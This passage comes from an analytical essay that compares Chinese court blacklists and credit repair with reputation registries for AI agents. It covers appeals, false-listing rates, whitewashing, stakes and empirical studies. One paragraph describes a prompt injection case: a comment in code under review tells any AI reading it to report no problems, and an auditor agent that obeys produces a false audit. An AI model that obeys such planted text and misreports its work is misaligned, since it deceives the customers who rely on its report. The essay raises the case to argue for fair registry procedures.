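The original decision stays in force during reconsideration, and the rules do not provide for a pause during the first review either. A debtor who wins only at the second court could therefore spend 40 days under the penalties, plus the time to deliver the decisions and correct the entry.

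These deadlines are short for a court, but they apply only to the listing. If the judgment itself is wrong, the debtor needs a retrial, which is why Jia's case took nine months. In a Shanghai case that Procuratorate Daily also describes, someone had signed a lease in another person's name. The victim asked the court for a retrial and lost, because the landlord insisted that the signature was genuine. No one found the real tenant until prosecutors stepped in. The tenant and the landlord then apologised in person.

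Courts must send the list to the agencies and banks that act on it. If an entry is wrong, courts must correct it in their own database within three working days, but the rules do not require them to tell everyone who received it.

### Copies, lawsuits and compensation

*A new paper by Marianne von Blomberg and Haixu Yu*, a study of legal remedies in China, found that successfully challenging a listing often achieves little. When an agency withdraws a listing, it stops publishing the entry, but copies in news reports and elsewhere stay up. The study mostly covers regulators' lists of companies, but copies of a court listing would cause the same problem. Individuals can be affected too. Jamie Horsley gives the example of a man whose bank still refused him a credit card after he had left the blacklist.

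An error can remain in copies of a record long after the original is corrected. In one American case, a lawyer filed a father's bankruptcy petition with the son's social security number and corrected the number the next day. A credit reporting agency allegedly missed the correction and kept the father's bankruptcy on the son's report for nine years. In 2022, an appeals court ruled for the agency, according to Orrick's *6th Circuit affirms FCRA summary judgment* (2022).

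Compensation seems to be rare. Chinese law allows courts to order apologies and payments when officials act unlawfully, but von Blomberg and Yu could not find a ruling that did so in a social credit case. Yan received relief money after prosecutors applied for it on his behalf, but this money is meant to help people in hardship, not to serve as damages for the mistake.

People who want to challenge a listing may not even know whom to sue. In Jiangsu, a construction bureau blacklisted a company for not paying migrant workers, and another agency then restricted the company from bidding for public contracts. The company sued the bureau, but the court said it should have sued the other agency. In other cases, courts have held that the agency running the blacklist was the right defendant. Joint punishment makes this confusion likely because one body makes the finding and another causes the loss.

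Courts have also disagreed about whether a listing is a punishment, which would require the agency to warn the target and hear a defence first. A company called Tianheng said that being listed for submitting forged documents had in effect ended its business for two years. Three courts ruled against it, holding that the agency was only publishing its decisions, as it was supposed to. But a court in Deyang ordered another agency to delete a record because it had neither warned the company it listed nor listened to it. Von Blomberg and Yu conclude that only a chance to object before publication can protect people effectively, because nobody can take the information back afterwards.

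Some newer rules are better. The social credit regulation in Chaoyang, a city in Liaoning province, took effect on 1 September 2026 and requires officials to warn people and hear their defence before listing them as serious offenders. When someone disputes a record, the city's credit information office must mark it as disputed and check it within three working days. If the record came from another body, that body has five working days to reply, and the office then has two working days to inform the applicant. If officials cannot verify the disputed information, they must delete it and record why.

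The regulation also requires a correction when a court or agency cancels the document behind a bad record. Whoever supplied the record has five working days to tell the credit office, which then has two more to correct or delete the record. One weakness is that the body that supplied a disputed record also checks it. If the applicant still objects, the office passes the case back to the same kind of body, and the regulation does not pause the penalties in the meantime.

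### How an agent could end up on a list by mistake

The errors that are likely to affect agents resemble the Chinese ones, but the evidence is different. The table below lists five of them.

| What really happened | What could show it | What the registry should do |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor used the agent's name | The operator's key did not sign the work | Remove the finding from the real agent |
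| A thief used the operator's key | Logins from unknown machines, or a theft report made before the complaint | Suspend the key and clear the operator, unless it was careless |
| A rival or blackmailer filed a false complaint | The delivered work, the payment record and the agent's logs | Delete the finding and sanction whoever filed it |
| Someone planted instructions in material that the agent read | The file containing the instructions | Clear the operator of intent, but keep the failure in the agent's score |
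| The agent had a fault that an update has since fixed | A test of the new version | Limit the finding to the old version |

Impersonation can be easy. In Ethereum's discussion of the first ERC-8004 draft, a participant pointed out that anyone could register a non-existent agent under someone else's web domain. The draft expected buyers to check the domain, where they would find that its owner had not listed the agent, but a buyer who skipped the check might blame the owner for the impostor's work. The real owner might also find the domain taken when they tried to register.

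A stolen key is more like Jia's credit card, because everything the thief does carries a valid signature. A registry that treats the signature as conclusive proof that the key's owner acted would make the same mistake as the bank.

Planted instructions have no close equivalent among debtors. Suppose a customer gives the security auditor a program to check, and the code contains a comment with instructions for any AI reading it to report no problems. If the auditor obeys, its report is false, although its operator did nothing dishonest. The operator should be able to get off an exclusion list for forgery by producing the comment. The auditor's score should still be lower, because other buyers need to know that it is easy to fool.

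An operator may also take a long time to discover the listing. Jia and Li Xiaolin found out when a payment or purchase failed, but a marketplace can stop showing an agent to buyers without sending an error message. The agent's operator would see only that business was slow. Anyone who refuses an agent because of a listing should tell the agent why and name the registry.

### When most of the list is wrong

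An invented example shows how many operators might need to appeal. A registry covers 1,000,000 agents, and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are bad. An automated detector catches 95% of the bad agents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It lists 4,750 bad agents and 9,950 good ones, so 68% of the listings are wrong.

If *b* is the share of agents that are bad, *d* the share of these that the detector catches, and *f* the share of good agents that it wrongly flags, then the proportion of wrong listings is

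$$\frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b)+db}$$

Catching every bad agent would hardly help, because 67% of the listings would still be wrong. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower that share to 17%. When misconduct is rare, a registry should therefore spend its money on avoiding false alarms before trying to catch the last few offenders.

It could also check each flagged agent a second time. If the second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first check's, about 4,510 bad agents and 100 good ones remain listed, so only 2% of the listings are wrong, though about 240 more bad agents go unlisted. But if the two checks share a weakness, such as misreading the same unusual log format, and half of the wrongly flagged agents fail both, 52% of the listings are still wrong.

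Appeals are a much weaker substitute for this second check, because many people do not appeal. Yan and Yuan both ignored genuine warnings, and an operator with a hundred agents may not bother to defend one. If 30% of the wrongly listed operators appealed, and 90% of those who appealed won, about 7,260 good agents would remain on the list. Even if no bad agent won an appeal, 60% of the listings would be wrong.

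A registry could feasibly check every flagged agent by hand. At half an hour each, 14,700 cases would take about 7,350 hours, or a year's work for four people. If that is too expensive, an expert could re-examine 400 listings chosen at random, which would give the error rate to within about five percentage points. The share of appeals that succeed would be a poor estimate of the error rate, because operators who appeal may differ from those who do not.

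### What an operator can do under ERC-8004

Ethereum's standard lets the target of a false review reply but not appeal. Anyone can attach a response to a review, so the security auditor could link to proof that it had run the tests or refunded the buyer. A service that looks for fake reviews could also label one as spam. Only the address that posted the review can revoke it. QuickNode's developer guide, updated in May 2026, and the *erc8004* software library on docs.rs include the same functions.

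A response to a review does not change the auditor's average, because the standard's summary function leaves responses out. Software that reads only the average will treat a review the same way whether or not somebody has disproved it. The reviewer's friends can also respond, and they could add more false accusations under the first.

Leaving revocation to the reviewer works well if the reviewer made an honest mistake. A malicious reviewer has no reason to revoke, except perhaps in return for payment. A reviewer who loses the key to their address cannot revoke a review. Revoked reviews remain on the blockchain, although the standard marks them as revoked and lets software exclude them.

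The Validation Registry is a little more flexible because an independent checker can submit a new verdict on the same job. A checker who wrongly failed the auditor could correct the record, but nobody else could make the checker do so.

Other developers have begun to add their own procedures. In Ethereum's discussion thread, one described a system for disputing whether an agent performed a computation correctly. Anyone has 24 hours to challenge a result before the system records it, or up to 48 hours when the network is busy. Hearing challenges before recording a result is sensible, but a human operator could easily miss such a short deadline over a weekend. The system also cannot decide whether a customer lied about a refund, because repeating a computation would not settle that.

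Appeals are more necessary when penalties are harder to escape. Under *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a wrongful penalty would stay with an agent even after the agent's owner unlinked the blockchain the penalty came from, unless somebody had the power to cancel it.

### A minimum procedure

For the security auditor, a fair procedure could be quite short:

1. Before an exclusion takes effect, the registry tells the operator which job it concerns, which rule the agent allegedly broke and how to respond. It sends the notice to the operator's verified address and shows it in the operator's account, so that nobody has to guess whether it is a scam.
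2. The operator receives the complaint and the evidence behind it, and can submit logs, payment records or an expert's report. The registry marks the finding as disputed and preserves its own copy of the evidence.
3. A named person who played no part in the original decision hears the appeal. They can use AI to search the logs, but they must give written reasons and have the power to cancel the listing.
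4. The decision is due within ten working days. If the registry misses the deadline, it suspends the penalties, and if it cannot verify the accusation, it deletes the listing.
5. In minor cases, the penalties stop while the appeal is under way.
6. If the operator wins, the registry sends the correction to everyone who uses the list and makes sure that they apply it.

In emergencies, the registry can impose the temporary hold described earlier before it sends the notice.

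The registry can decide which cases are minor by comparing the harm each kind of mistake would do during the appeal. Suppose the penalties would cost an honest auditor $4,000 over those two weeks, and a dishonest one could take $1,000 from buyers if it kept working. The earlier formula gives a threshold of 4,000 / (4,000 + 1,000), or 80%, so the registry should pause the penalties unless it is at least 80% sure that the operator is guilty. If an agent could instead do $200,000 of damage by leaking medical records, the threshold would fall to about 2%, and the penalties should almost always continue.

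The Chinese court rules leave out the sixth step. Notifying each marketplace may not be enough, since the American credit agency allegedly missed a correction in a public court file. A safer method is to make every copy of a listing expire after, say, 24 hours unless the marketplace downloads it again. A marketplace that forgot to check would then lose valid listings as well as wrong ones, so it would have a reason to keep its copies current. On a blockchain, where nobody can delete the original entry, the registry would have to publish a cancellation and require marketplaces to look for it.

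### When attackers appeal too

A fair procedure also helps dishonest operators. In one of the July 2025 cases, a debtor surnamed Di told a court that cancer treatment required trips to Beijing and other cities. The court temporarily lifted the blacklisting and the consumption restriction. Di then went to Hong Kong and Macau several times to spend money and gamble. After the court found out, police detained Di, who faced prosecution for refusing to obey a judgment.

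Operators of bad agents could abuse appeals more easily, because an AI model can write thousands of plausible appeals in an afternoon. Each one could delay a penalty or take up a reviewer's time. They could also use the evidence they received to learn how the detector works, then adjust their agents to avoid it. In the invented example, the operators of all 4,750 bad agents on the list might appeal repeatedly, and honest operators would then wait longer for a hearing.

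This is a good reason to limit the relief an appellant gets while an appeal is pending. Di's court could have allowed travel only to the hospital and only on appointment dates. A registry could let the auditor accept small jobs during its appeal, with customers' payments held until they had checked the work.

A deposit can discourage the remaining abuse. If an operator has a chance *q* of winning an appeal, loses a deposit *D* if it fails, and can gain *G* by cheating while the penalties are paused, a hopeless appeal stops being worthwhile when

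$$(1-q)D > G$$

If the limits on small jobs keep *G* down to $100 and a guilty operator has a 5% chance of winning an appeal, a deposit of $110 is enough. An honest operator with a 90% chance of winning would lose $11 on average. Most businesses can afford that, but the registry could waive the deposit for a small operator with a verified identity and no previous failed appeals.

Protecting the detector is more difficult. The registry can withhold the detector's code and still show the operator the passage in the report that describes a test and the log where that test is missing. But if the only evidence is that a model gave the agent a risk score of 0.93, the operator has no specific claim to rebut. In that case, the registry should investigate the agent but not exclude it based on the score alone.

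Each operator should also get only one appeal per finding unless it has new evidence. This limit depends on knowing who the operator is, because an attacker with fifty anonymous identities could file fifty appeals and have penalties paused fifty times. An unverified operator should still get a hearing, but its penalties can stay in place until it wins.

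## Ending a listing and preventing return under a new name

An appeal does not help an operator that really did order the forged audit. That operator wants to know when its listing will end and whether it can do anything to end it sooner. If the wait is too long, it can abandon its name and register another, which a Chinese debtor cannot do. A registry must therefore consider the price of a new name when it sets the length of its listings.

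### How a court listing ends

For Chen, the furniture maker, the way off the court blacklist depends on why the court listed her. If it found that she could pay and refused, the listing is open-ended, as China Justice Observer explains. It lasts until one of several events occurs. The main ones are:

- Chen pays, or the court collects the money.
- She settles with the timber supplier and carries out the settlement.
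- The supplier asks the court in writing to remove her, and the court agrees.
- The court has closed that round of enforcement, at least two online searches have found nothing to seize, and nobody has offered a useful lead.
- A retrial or bankruptcy case leads the court to suspend enforcement.

The court then has three working days to delete her entry. It can list her again if she later meets one of the six grounds. If the court deleted her entry because the supplier asked, the supplier must wait six months before asking the court to relist her.

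Under the other five grounds, such as hiding property or ignoring the property report, a listing lasts two years. The Supreme People's Court's blacklist rules let a court add one to three years for serious violence or threats, or for several kinds of dishonest conduct. When the term ends, the court must delete the entry even if the debtor has not paid.

These two tracks produce an odd result, because paying does not automatically end a fixed-term listing. Suppose Chen ignored the property report and then paid everything in the third month. The court could remove her early but wouldn't have to. A richer debtor who refused for a year and then paid would be off the list within three working days. The fixed term can be defended as a penalty for defying the court, separate from the debt, but it weakens the debtor's reason to pay. Debtors on a fixed term also can't use the exit for people with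 nothing to seize.

Many people leave the list. Economic Daily reported in October 2026 that the courts made 2.34 million new listings in 2025, while people returned to the market through credit repair in 2.67 million cases. The totals do not measure how long those people had waited.

### What credit repair changes

Regulators' records follow separate rules. According to CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* (2025), China's planning agency issued new credit repair measures on 20 November 2025, and they took effect the following April. The measures sort bad records into three classes.

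| Class of record | Earliest repair | Longest publication |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a warning | As soon as the firm has met its obligations | 3 months, and usually none |
| Ordinary, such as a larger fine | 3 months | 1 year |
| Serious, such as a lost licence or a place on a serious offenders' list | 1 year | 3 years |

To repair its record under the credit repair measures, a firm must wait out the minimum period, correct the misconduct, meet every obligation that came with the penalty, and publicly pledge that its documents are genuine. Repair is free, and the Credit China website should normally answer within ten working days. If a firm lies in its application, it gets a new bad record that stays public for three years, and it cannot repair the old one during that time.

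After repair, the platforms stop publishing and sharing the firm's record and agencies lift the penalties, but the record is not erased. Economic Daily described the firm's status as changing from "unrepaired" to "repaired", with the historical facts left in place. The agency that made the finding can presumably still consult the record if the firm offends again. The court rules provide for deleting a debtor's entry, but this removes only the listing, not the judgment behind it.

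The measures also address the outdated copies of records that have kept people under penalties after their names were cleared. Private credit services that take data from Credit China must keep their copies consistent with it. If a service harms somebody by updating too slowly, the body that runs the Credit China website can cut off its access to the data.

The central bank went further for small borrowers. Its credit reports normally show a default for five years after repayment. Under a one-off policy explained by Securities Times, the bank changed the status on some people's reports from overdue to normal and the overdue amount to zero. The policy covered people who had fallen behind on loans by no more than 10,000 yuan between 2020 and 2025 and who repaid by 31 March 2026. Although nobody had to apply, Economic Daily reported that intermediaries used forged official documents to sell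 "complete" repair to people who did not qualify. An agent registry should expect a similar trade if operators cannot easily find out how a listing ends.

Most tax offenders seem to wait out their listing rather than seek repair. *今年已有1219户重大税收违法失信主体修复信用* (刘, 2026) reports that tax offices stopped publishing 12,028 serious offenders in the first nine months of 2026. Only 1,219, about 10%, were removed early by paying what they owed, an average of 1.1 million yuan. The rest presumably reached the end of their terms. Some may have had no money, and others may have found waiting cheaper. Tax offices now send repair instructions with the notice of listing, and early removals rose 31% from the year before.

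The rules that took effect in October 2026 allow serious offenders in finance to be removed early, after one year, if they meet three conditions, according to Economic Information Daily. A minimum term like this makes sense for deliberate fraud, because otherwise a fraudster could expect only to have to repay the money if caught.

### When a penalty stops people earning

A penalty can also stop people from earning the money they need to end it. A court in Tumd Right Banner, Inner Mongolia, barred a trader surnamed Wang from leaving China over an unpaid debt of 100,000 yuan. Wang ran an export business with 20 employees and sales of about 5 million yuan a year, and the ban soon put several orders at risk. Wang paid, and the court lifted the ban.

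Baotou News presented the case as a success in November 2026, and it was one for the creditor. But the ban worked because Wang could raise the money. If Wang had been short of cash, the ban would have destroyed the orders that might have paid the debt, and perhaps the jobs of 20 people who owed nothing.

The outlet also reported a broader complaint that many people under penalties struggle to get financing and that their records remain long after they have settled their debts. The court opened a repair office in June to address this, and by the end of October it had handled 81 applications, taking two days on average. That speed suggests that the earlier delays were mostly administrative.

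CCTV News reported in August 2026 that bad records had kept bankrupt firms from completing a reorganisation, but the firms did not qualify to have the records repaired first. Beijing now hides the records temporarily and labels the firm as carrying out a reorganisation plan. The national measures provide for the same relief, and the records return if the plan fails.

An agent registry could copy this. Suppose the operator behind the forged audit owes its customers $3,000 in refunds, and no marketplace will let it work. The registry could give it a "repaying" status that permits small jobs outside security auditing. Marketplaces would hold the payments until customers had checked the work, then send part of the money to the people the operator had cheated. If the operator missed its repayments, the registry would restore the full exclusion.

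### Why long listings fail when names are cheap

A company in Beijing can also leave the regulator's lists without repair if its owner lawfully dissolves it. The city's system then removes the company from the lists and stops publishing its penalties. CCTV News did not mention any rule for an owner who then opens another company. Penalties on legal representatives may affect some of these owners, and dissolving a company takes time and paperwork that abandoning an AI agent does not.

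The ease of starting again limits how long a listing can usefully be. Let *L* be what exclusion costs an operator each month, *T* the length of the listing in months, and *C* the cost of starting again, including the business lost while a new name builds up a record. The operator is better off whitewashing when

$$L \times T > C$$

If exclusion costs an operator $500 a month and a fresh start costs $3,000, the operator will switch to a new name when a listing lasts longer than six months. Extending the term to five years would not increase the penalty, and the registry would lose track of the operator. The registry must raise the cost of a fresh start, *C*, before it can use longer terms.

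### Who pays for cheap pseudonyms

Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* concerns what happens when *C* is close to zero. When two players meet in their model, each can cooperate or cheat, and each can see the history attached to the other's name.

In a hypothetical deal, two honest players gain $10 each. A player who cheats an honest partner gains $20, and the partner loses $10. If everybody trusts newcomers, a cheat can take $20, change its name and cheat someone else, and keep doing this indefinitely.

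Now suppose that established players cheat each newcomer once, and trust it afterwards only if it cooperated anyway. Cheating still brings a player an extra $10 in the current deal. But if it then takes a new name, it loses $10 in the next deal instead of gaining $10, which leaves it $20 worse off in that deal. Cheating therefore no longer pays unless the player cares much less about the next deal than about this one.

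An honest newcomer pays these dues too. It loses $10 in its first deal and its partner gains $20, so together they gain $10 instead of the $20 that two honest players would have shared. The social cost in the paper's title is this $10 shortfall, repeated for every newcomer.

A kinder community might distrust newcomers only when somebody had recently cheated and disappeared. This could work in a small group that never made mistakes. But in a large population where people sometimes cheat by accident, somebody has nearly always cheated recently, so the community would distrust newcomers nearly all the time. The kinder rule therefore cannot do much better than always distrusting newcomers.

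In an agent market, dues could take the form of low prices. A new security auditor might have to charge $5 instead of $20 for its first 50 jobs, giving up $750 in fees. Waiting periods are a weaker form of dues for software, since an operator can register a hundred agents at once and keep them in reserve until they are old enough.

### Honest work or one theft

Dues discourage newcomers from cheating, but a seller that has paid them and built a good reputation can steal more. Gatta and colleagues built their model around this problem. In the model, an agent's reputation has a level, which is how good its ratings are, and a maturity, which is how much evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine how much business customers give the agent.

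In the simulations, the amount of business an agent gets is the square root of level times maturity. An agent with a level of 0.9 gets about 19% of the maximum if its maturity is 0.04, and about 85% if its maturity is 0.81. An agent with a near-perfect score from a few customers therefore gets much less business than one with the same score from many.

In each period, the agent chooses between honest service and a single theft. If it works honestly, it earns a fee and can improve its later ratings by spending more on quality. If it steals, it takes part of the value in its care but loses any stake, which is money it deposited in advance.

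Comparing only the present period, theft pays when

$$[\theta - f - s(1-a)]v - k > 0$$

where:

- *v* is the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent.
- *θ* is the share of that value the agent can steal.
- *f* is the fee for honest work, as a share of *v*.
- *s* is the stake, also as a share of *v*.
- *a* is the cost of locking up each dollar of stake for the period, such as interest the agent could have earned elsewhere.
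- *k* is the fixed cost of starting again.

A thief gets (*θ* − *s*)*v* − *k*, while an honest agent gets (*f* − *as*)*v*, and the condition comes from the difference between the two. It leaves out what honest agents spend on quality, and including that spending would make theft more attractive.

Take *v* = 1, *θ* = 0.5, *f* = 0.05, *a* = 0.05 and *k* = 0.005, and let one unit be $1,000. Without a stake, the agent can steal $500 and start again for $5, or earn an honest $50. Theft leaves it $445 better off, a gain of 0.445. If a better reputation doubles the agent's business, the gain rises to $895. To remove the gain at the original size, the stake must be

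$$s = \frac{0.445}{0.95} \approx 0.47$$

or about $468 for every $1,000 of business. Locking up that money costs the honest agent $23, nearly half its fee. This cost falls sharply if the money is tied up only briefly. At 5% a year, holding the stake for a week would cost less than 50 cents.

The calculation also assumes that cheating is always caught, which is optimistic for a forged audit that the buyer cannot judge. If the agent lost its stake only half the time when it cheated, the stake would have to be about 0.99, almost the full value of the business. Stakes therefore work best where delivery is easy to prove, and a registry that has trouble finding forgeries cannot compensate by requiring a modest deposit.

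### What future income adds

An agent that steals may also give up years of fees. The full model multiplies each later period's income by a discount factor, *β*, which is closer to 1 when customers arrive often. At *β* = 0.95, a steady fee of 0.05 is worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.95) = 1 in total. The agent in the example would give up 1 to steal 0.5, so it would stay honest without any stake.

This holds only if the thief can never rebuild its reputation. If a new name were immediately as good as the old one, theft would again leave the thief 0.445 better off. Real markets fall between these extremes.

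Future fees also determine whether an agent becomes safer as its reputation grows. When reputations change very slowly and there is no stake, Gatta and colleagues show that a better reputation makes theft more tempting if

$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\beta}$$

and less tempting if the inequality is reversed. In other words, the outcome depends on whether one theft is worth more than all the fees from the same business. With the example's numbers, the balance tips at *β* = 0.9. An auditor with a steady stream of small jobs would become safer as its reputation grew, but one that got a few huge jobs at long intervals could become more dangerous.

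Their simulations also compare making a thief start from nothing with letting it keep its history but lowering its score. Theft is generally the best choice in fewer situations under the first punishment. The deterrent is the loss of the old record, so a registry does not need to give cheats new numbers. It can keep the agent's number and the finding on display and stop counting its earlier praise.

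In the model, a larger stake never increases what honest agents spend on quality and can reduce it, because growing the business becomes less profitable. If locking up the stake costs more than the fee, honest work makes a loss. Gatta and colleagues therefore favour the smallest stake that prevents theft. They have not yet tested the model against data from a real market, so the direction of the effects it predicts is more useful than its exact numbers.

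### What each remedy costs honest newcomers

Every way of making a fresh start harder also keeps out some honest people.

| Remedy | Effect on a returning cheat | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Each new name costs money | Sellers who expect to earn little |
| Stake | It must risk money again | Sellers without savings or credit |
| Verified operator | The old finding follows it | People who need anonymity or lack accepted documents |
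| Non-transferable identity | It cannot buy somebody else's good record | Owners who want to sell an honest business |
| Payment limit | A new name can take only small sums | Newcomers without connections, especially those offering large jobs |

Friedman and Resnick found that entry fees let people trust newcomers but exclude players with low earnings. In the example above, a fee alone would deter theft only if it raised the total cost of starting again to $450, which an honest agent would need nine periods to earn back. A fixed fee also becomes too small as the agent's business grows. At $10,000 of business, starting again would have to cost $4,500.

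A stake can grow with the business, and an honest agent gets it back. The main barrier is capital, since an agent handling $10,000 would need to lock up nearly $4,700. Paying interest on stakes would lower the cost of holding them, as Gatta and colleagues suggest, but it would not help a seller with no money to deposit.

Verifying operators demands less cash from small sellers and lets a registry use longer listings, provided that it reaches the people behind a company.

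Making identities non-transferable prevents a cheat from returning under a bought name. If an auditor identity with a clean record and two years of good ratings sells for $200, a cheat can return for $200, however high the entry fee for new agents. But banning sales achieves little if new names remain free. The single pseudonym per person that Friedman and Resnick proposed would solve that problem, but a wrongly listed person would have no other name to use. Fair appeals and an end date would therefore matter as much as they do for people with lifelong Chinese identity numbers.

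Payment limits accept that some cheats will return. Without a stake, the one-period condition makes theft unprofitable as long as

$$v < \frac{k}{\theta - f}$$

If starting again under a new name costs $5, a market could safely offer a newcomer only about $11 of business at a time. A newcomer whose smallest useful audit costs $200 would get no work.

*AgentValve* bases its limits on relationships instead. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust connects the buyer to the seller and can cover the price. The system reserves that capacity during the job, then releases it after good or neutral feedback or permanently uses it up after bad feedback. A cheating agent that returns under a new name starts without the trust its old name had earned. In tests that simulated payments on a network based on Ethereum transactions, buyers' possible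 losses stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 fake identities.

A malicious buyer could use false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. Before it can do this, it must pay honest sellers, and the system limits the length of each chain. If chains can have at most four links, each dollar the attacker has paid can destroy no more than $3 of trust. The attacker may get useful work for its money, so the attack could cost it less than the amount it paid.

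A new seller can pay for its first link from one of a set of agents that the system assumes to be honest. Whoever chooses those agents has considerable power over who can enter the market. Approving an ordinary payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, which hardly matters for a $20 audit but rules out sales worth a cent or two. The limit also covers only the payment, while a forged $20 audit can leave a security hole that costs the buyer $1 million. Any stake based on the price of the job has the same problem.

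A registry could let newcomers choose which entry requirement to meet. An operator with a registered company could verify its identity, an anonymous one could post a stake, and one that could do neither could start with $11 jobs. This would shut out fewer people than any single requirement. But a cheat would choose whichever option was easiest to repeat, so the registry would have to make each one strong enough on its own. For example, if an email address counted as verification, someone planning a theft would use that instead of posting a $468 stake.

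## Measuring whether listing and scoring change behaviour

Stakes, dues and long listings burden honest operators, so they are worthwhile only if fewer people get cheated as a result. China's courts have blacklisted debtors for 13 years, long enough to test whether listing changes behaviour. The courts have published many encouraging figures, but these don't compare listed debtors with similar debtors left off the list.

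### Did the court blacklist make debtors pay?

China Daily's *Top court vows more pressure on defaulters* (2019) reports that 3.51 million defaulters had complied with judgments by January 2019. The share of judgments that defendants obeyed voluntarily rose from 45% in 2015 to 57% in 2017. Agarwal, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Regional Power*, cite earlier court figures showing that only about 30% of judgment debtors complied voluntarily between 2008 and 2012.

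These numbers are consistent with the list working, but also with other explanations. The list began in October 2013, so the 12-point rise between 2015 and 2017 does not compare a period with the list to one without it. Several other things changed around the same time. In 2014 the courts opened an online platform through which judges can find and freeze debtors' bank accounts, cars and property, and by the end of 2018 they had used it in more than 60 million cases. A debtor whose account is frozen has a good reason to pay, even if nobody has published their name. The court credited both the platform and the restrictions on debtors.

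The joint punishment agreement of 2016 and the wider listing grounds of 2017 also fall within these years. Debtors face the threat of prosecution too. Cao reported that courts convicted 4,461 people in 2025 of refusing to comply with rulings. One of them, a debtor in Jiangsu, had taken 25 trips abroad while under a consumption restriction and moved money through his parents-in-law's bank cards.

The courts also count blocked journeys, which had reached 17.4 million flights and 5.47 million train trips by December 2018. These figures show that the ban was enforced, but every blocked trip involves someone who has still not paid, and repeated attempts by the same debtor may each be counted.

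The recent fall in new listings is also hard to interpret, because other court measures would reduce listings even if the blacklist deterred nobody. At a court in one part of Inner Mongolia, judges now phone people who have lost a case and urge them to pay before enforcement starts. The court also opened a debt restructuring centre in 2024 that has resolved more than 2,500 cases, the Supreme People's Court reported in August 2026.

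The list could therefore account for most of the 12-point rise or for almost none of it. No published study appears to have isolated the list's effect on whether debtors pay.

### What independent studies measured

Better evidence on public shaming comes from private lenders. *Shaming Microloan Delinquents* describes a randomised experiment with loan applicants in 40 Chinese villages. Some application forms warned that the lender might write the names of people more than 40 days late on a blackboard outside its village office. Without the warning, 79.5% of borrowers fell behind and the individual delinquency rate was 15.2%. The warning cut the share of borrowers who fell behind by 18.6% and the delinquency rate by 5.6%. The delinquency rate fell to 9.6% if the 5.6% is in percentage points, or to about 14.3% if it is a relative change.

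The researchers attribute most of the effect to shame, and some to borrowers' fear that neighbours would stop helping them in hard times. A name on a national website may cause less shame than one on a blackboard that the whole village walks past. The experiment also tested a warning given before people borrowed, while a court deals with people already in debt.

Shaming people after they fall behind on a debt can backfire. *Angry Borrowers* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studied debt collectors who contacted the friends and relatives of late borrowers. The collectors had too many cases to pursue them all, so the study could compare borrowers whose contacts heard about the debt with borrowers the collectors never got to. The tactic substantially raised defaults, especially among men and people who could borrow elsewhere, and the researchers think angry borrowers were retaliating. The comparison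 is weaker than a randomised one because collectors may have chosen cases partly by how likely people were to pay. Debtors also have less scope to retaliate against a court that can freeze their accounts.

The two studies suggest that much of the deterrent effect may come from a clear warning, and that publishing a name afterwards needs some other justification, such as protecting the next lender. The method used in *Angry Borrowers* would also work for studying the court blacklist. If a backlog delayed some listings for reasons unrelated to the debtors, a researcher could compare how many people paid among those whose listings were delayed and those whose listings were not.

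To study how the list affects everyone else, Agarwal and colleagues matched the card spending of 432,088 bank customers, from June 2013 to December 2015, with the number of debtors that local courts had listed. When listed debtors rose by one percentage point, residents' spending fell by 10.39% the following month, then recovered within about three months. People cut back on luxuries but not on necessities, and applied for fewer credit cards, although banks approved applications at the same rate as before.

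A one-point rise is very large, since blacklists covered only about 0.5% of the population in the 28 model cities that MERICS studied. If the relationship is proportional, a rise of 0.1 points would reduce spending by about 1%. The researchers checked whether local economic trouble explained the result and concluded that it did not. But the list started nationwide on a single day, so there is no region without it to compare against. If the effect is real, publishing debtors' names also costs shopkeepers who are not debtors some of their sales.

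*Social credit system and the alleviation of investment–financing maturity mismatch in China* used the social credit system's introduction as a natural experiment and found that firms relied less on short-term loans to pay for long-term investments, particularly firms that had trouble borrowing. Lenders may have had better information, but the result does not show that firms became more honest.

The evidence from the city pilots comes mostly from what people say. One Rongcheng resident reported driving more carefully, but nobody compared accident rates there with those in a similar city. In Genia Kostka's 2018 online survey of 2,209 people in China, about 80% approved of social credit systems and about 1% disapproved. Some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise a government policy, and people can approve of a system without changing their behaviour.

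### Reputation experiments with language models

Researchers can rerun a market of AI agents with and without a reputation system, which no court can do with debtors. Reruns are also cheap, and one run of the experiment in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) cost between 9 cents and $10.

The experiment used a donor game with 12 agents. In each of 12 rounds, one agent in a pair could give some of its resources to the other, who received twice that amount. No pair met twice, so donors could benefit from giving only if other agents learned about it. Donors saw what their partner had given in the previous round, and what that partner's previous partner had given before that. After the 12 rounds, the richest half survived and passed their strategies on to newcomers, and this continued for ten generations.

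Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous in three of five runs, while groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did not. In those three runs, the first generation gave away at least 50% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in Claude's other two runs. The effect of the same information about past conduct therefore varied with the model and with how generous the group happened to be at the start.

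Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a fuller system called RepuNet in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini described their own and each other's reputations, gossiped, and chose whom to stay in contact with. The researchers tested the system in three situations, five times each, and then removed parts of it. The table shows cooperation in the last five rounds.

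| | Prisoner's dilemma | Joining an energy-saving scheme | Investing with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These effects are large, but some of the improvement could come from asking agents to reflect. Agents with reputations received extra prompts asking them to judge themselves and others, and the comparison did not include agents who received equally long prompts about something else. In the energy-saving scheme, about 90% of the gossip was positive, so a registry that relied on agents to report misconduct might record little of it.

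Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested more directly whether agents follow incentives. In their donation game, helping costs the donor *c* and gives the recipient *b*. If the game has no known end and everyone hears how donors behaved, cooperation can last when

$$\gamma \geq \frac{c}{b}$$

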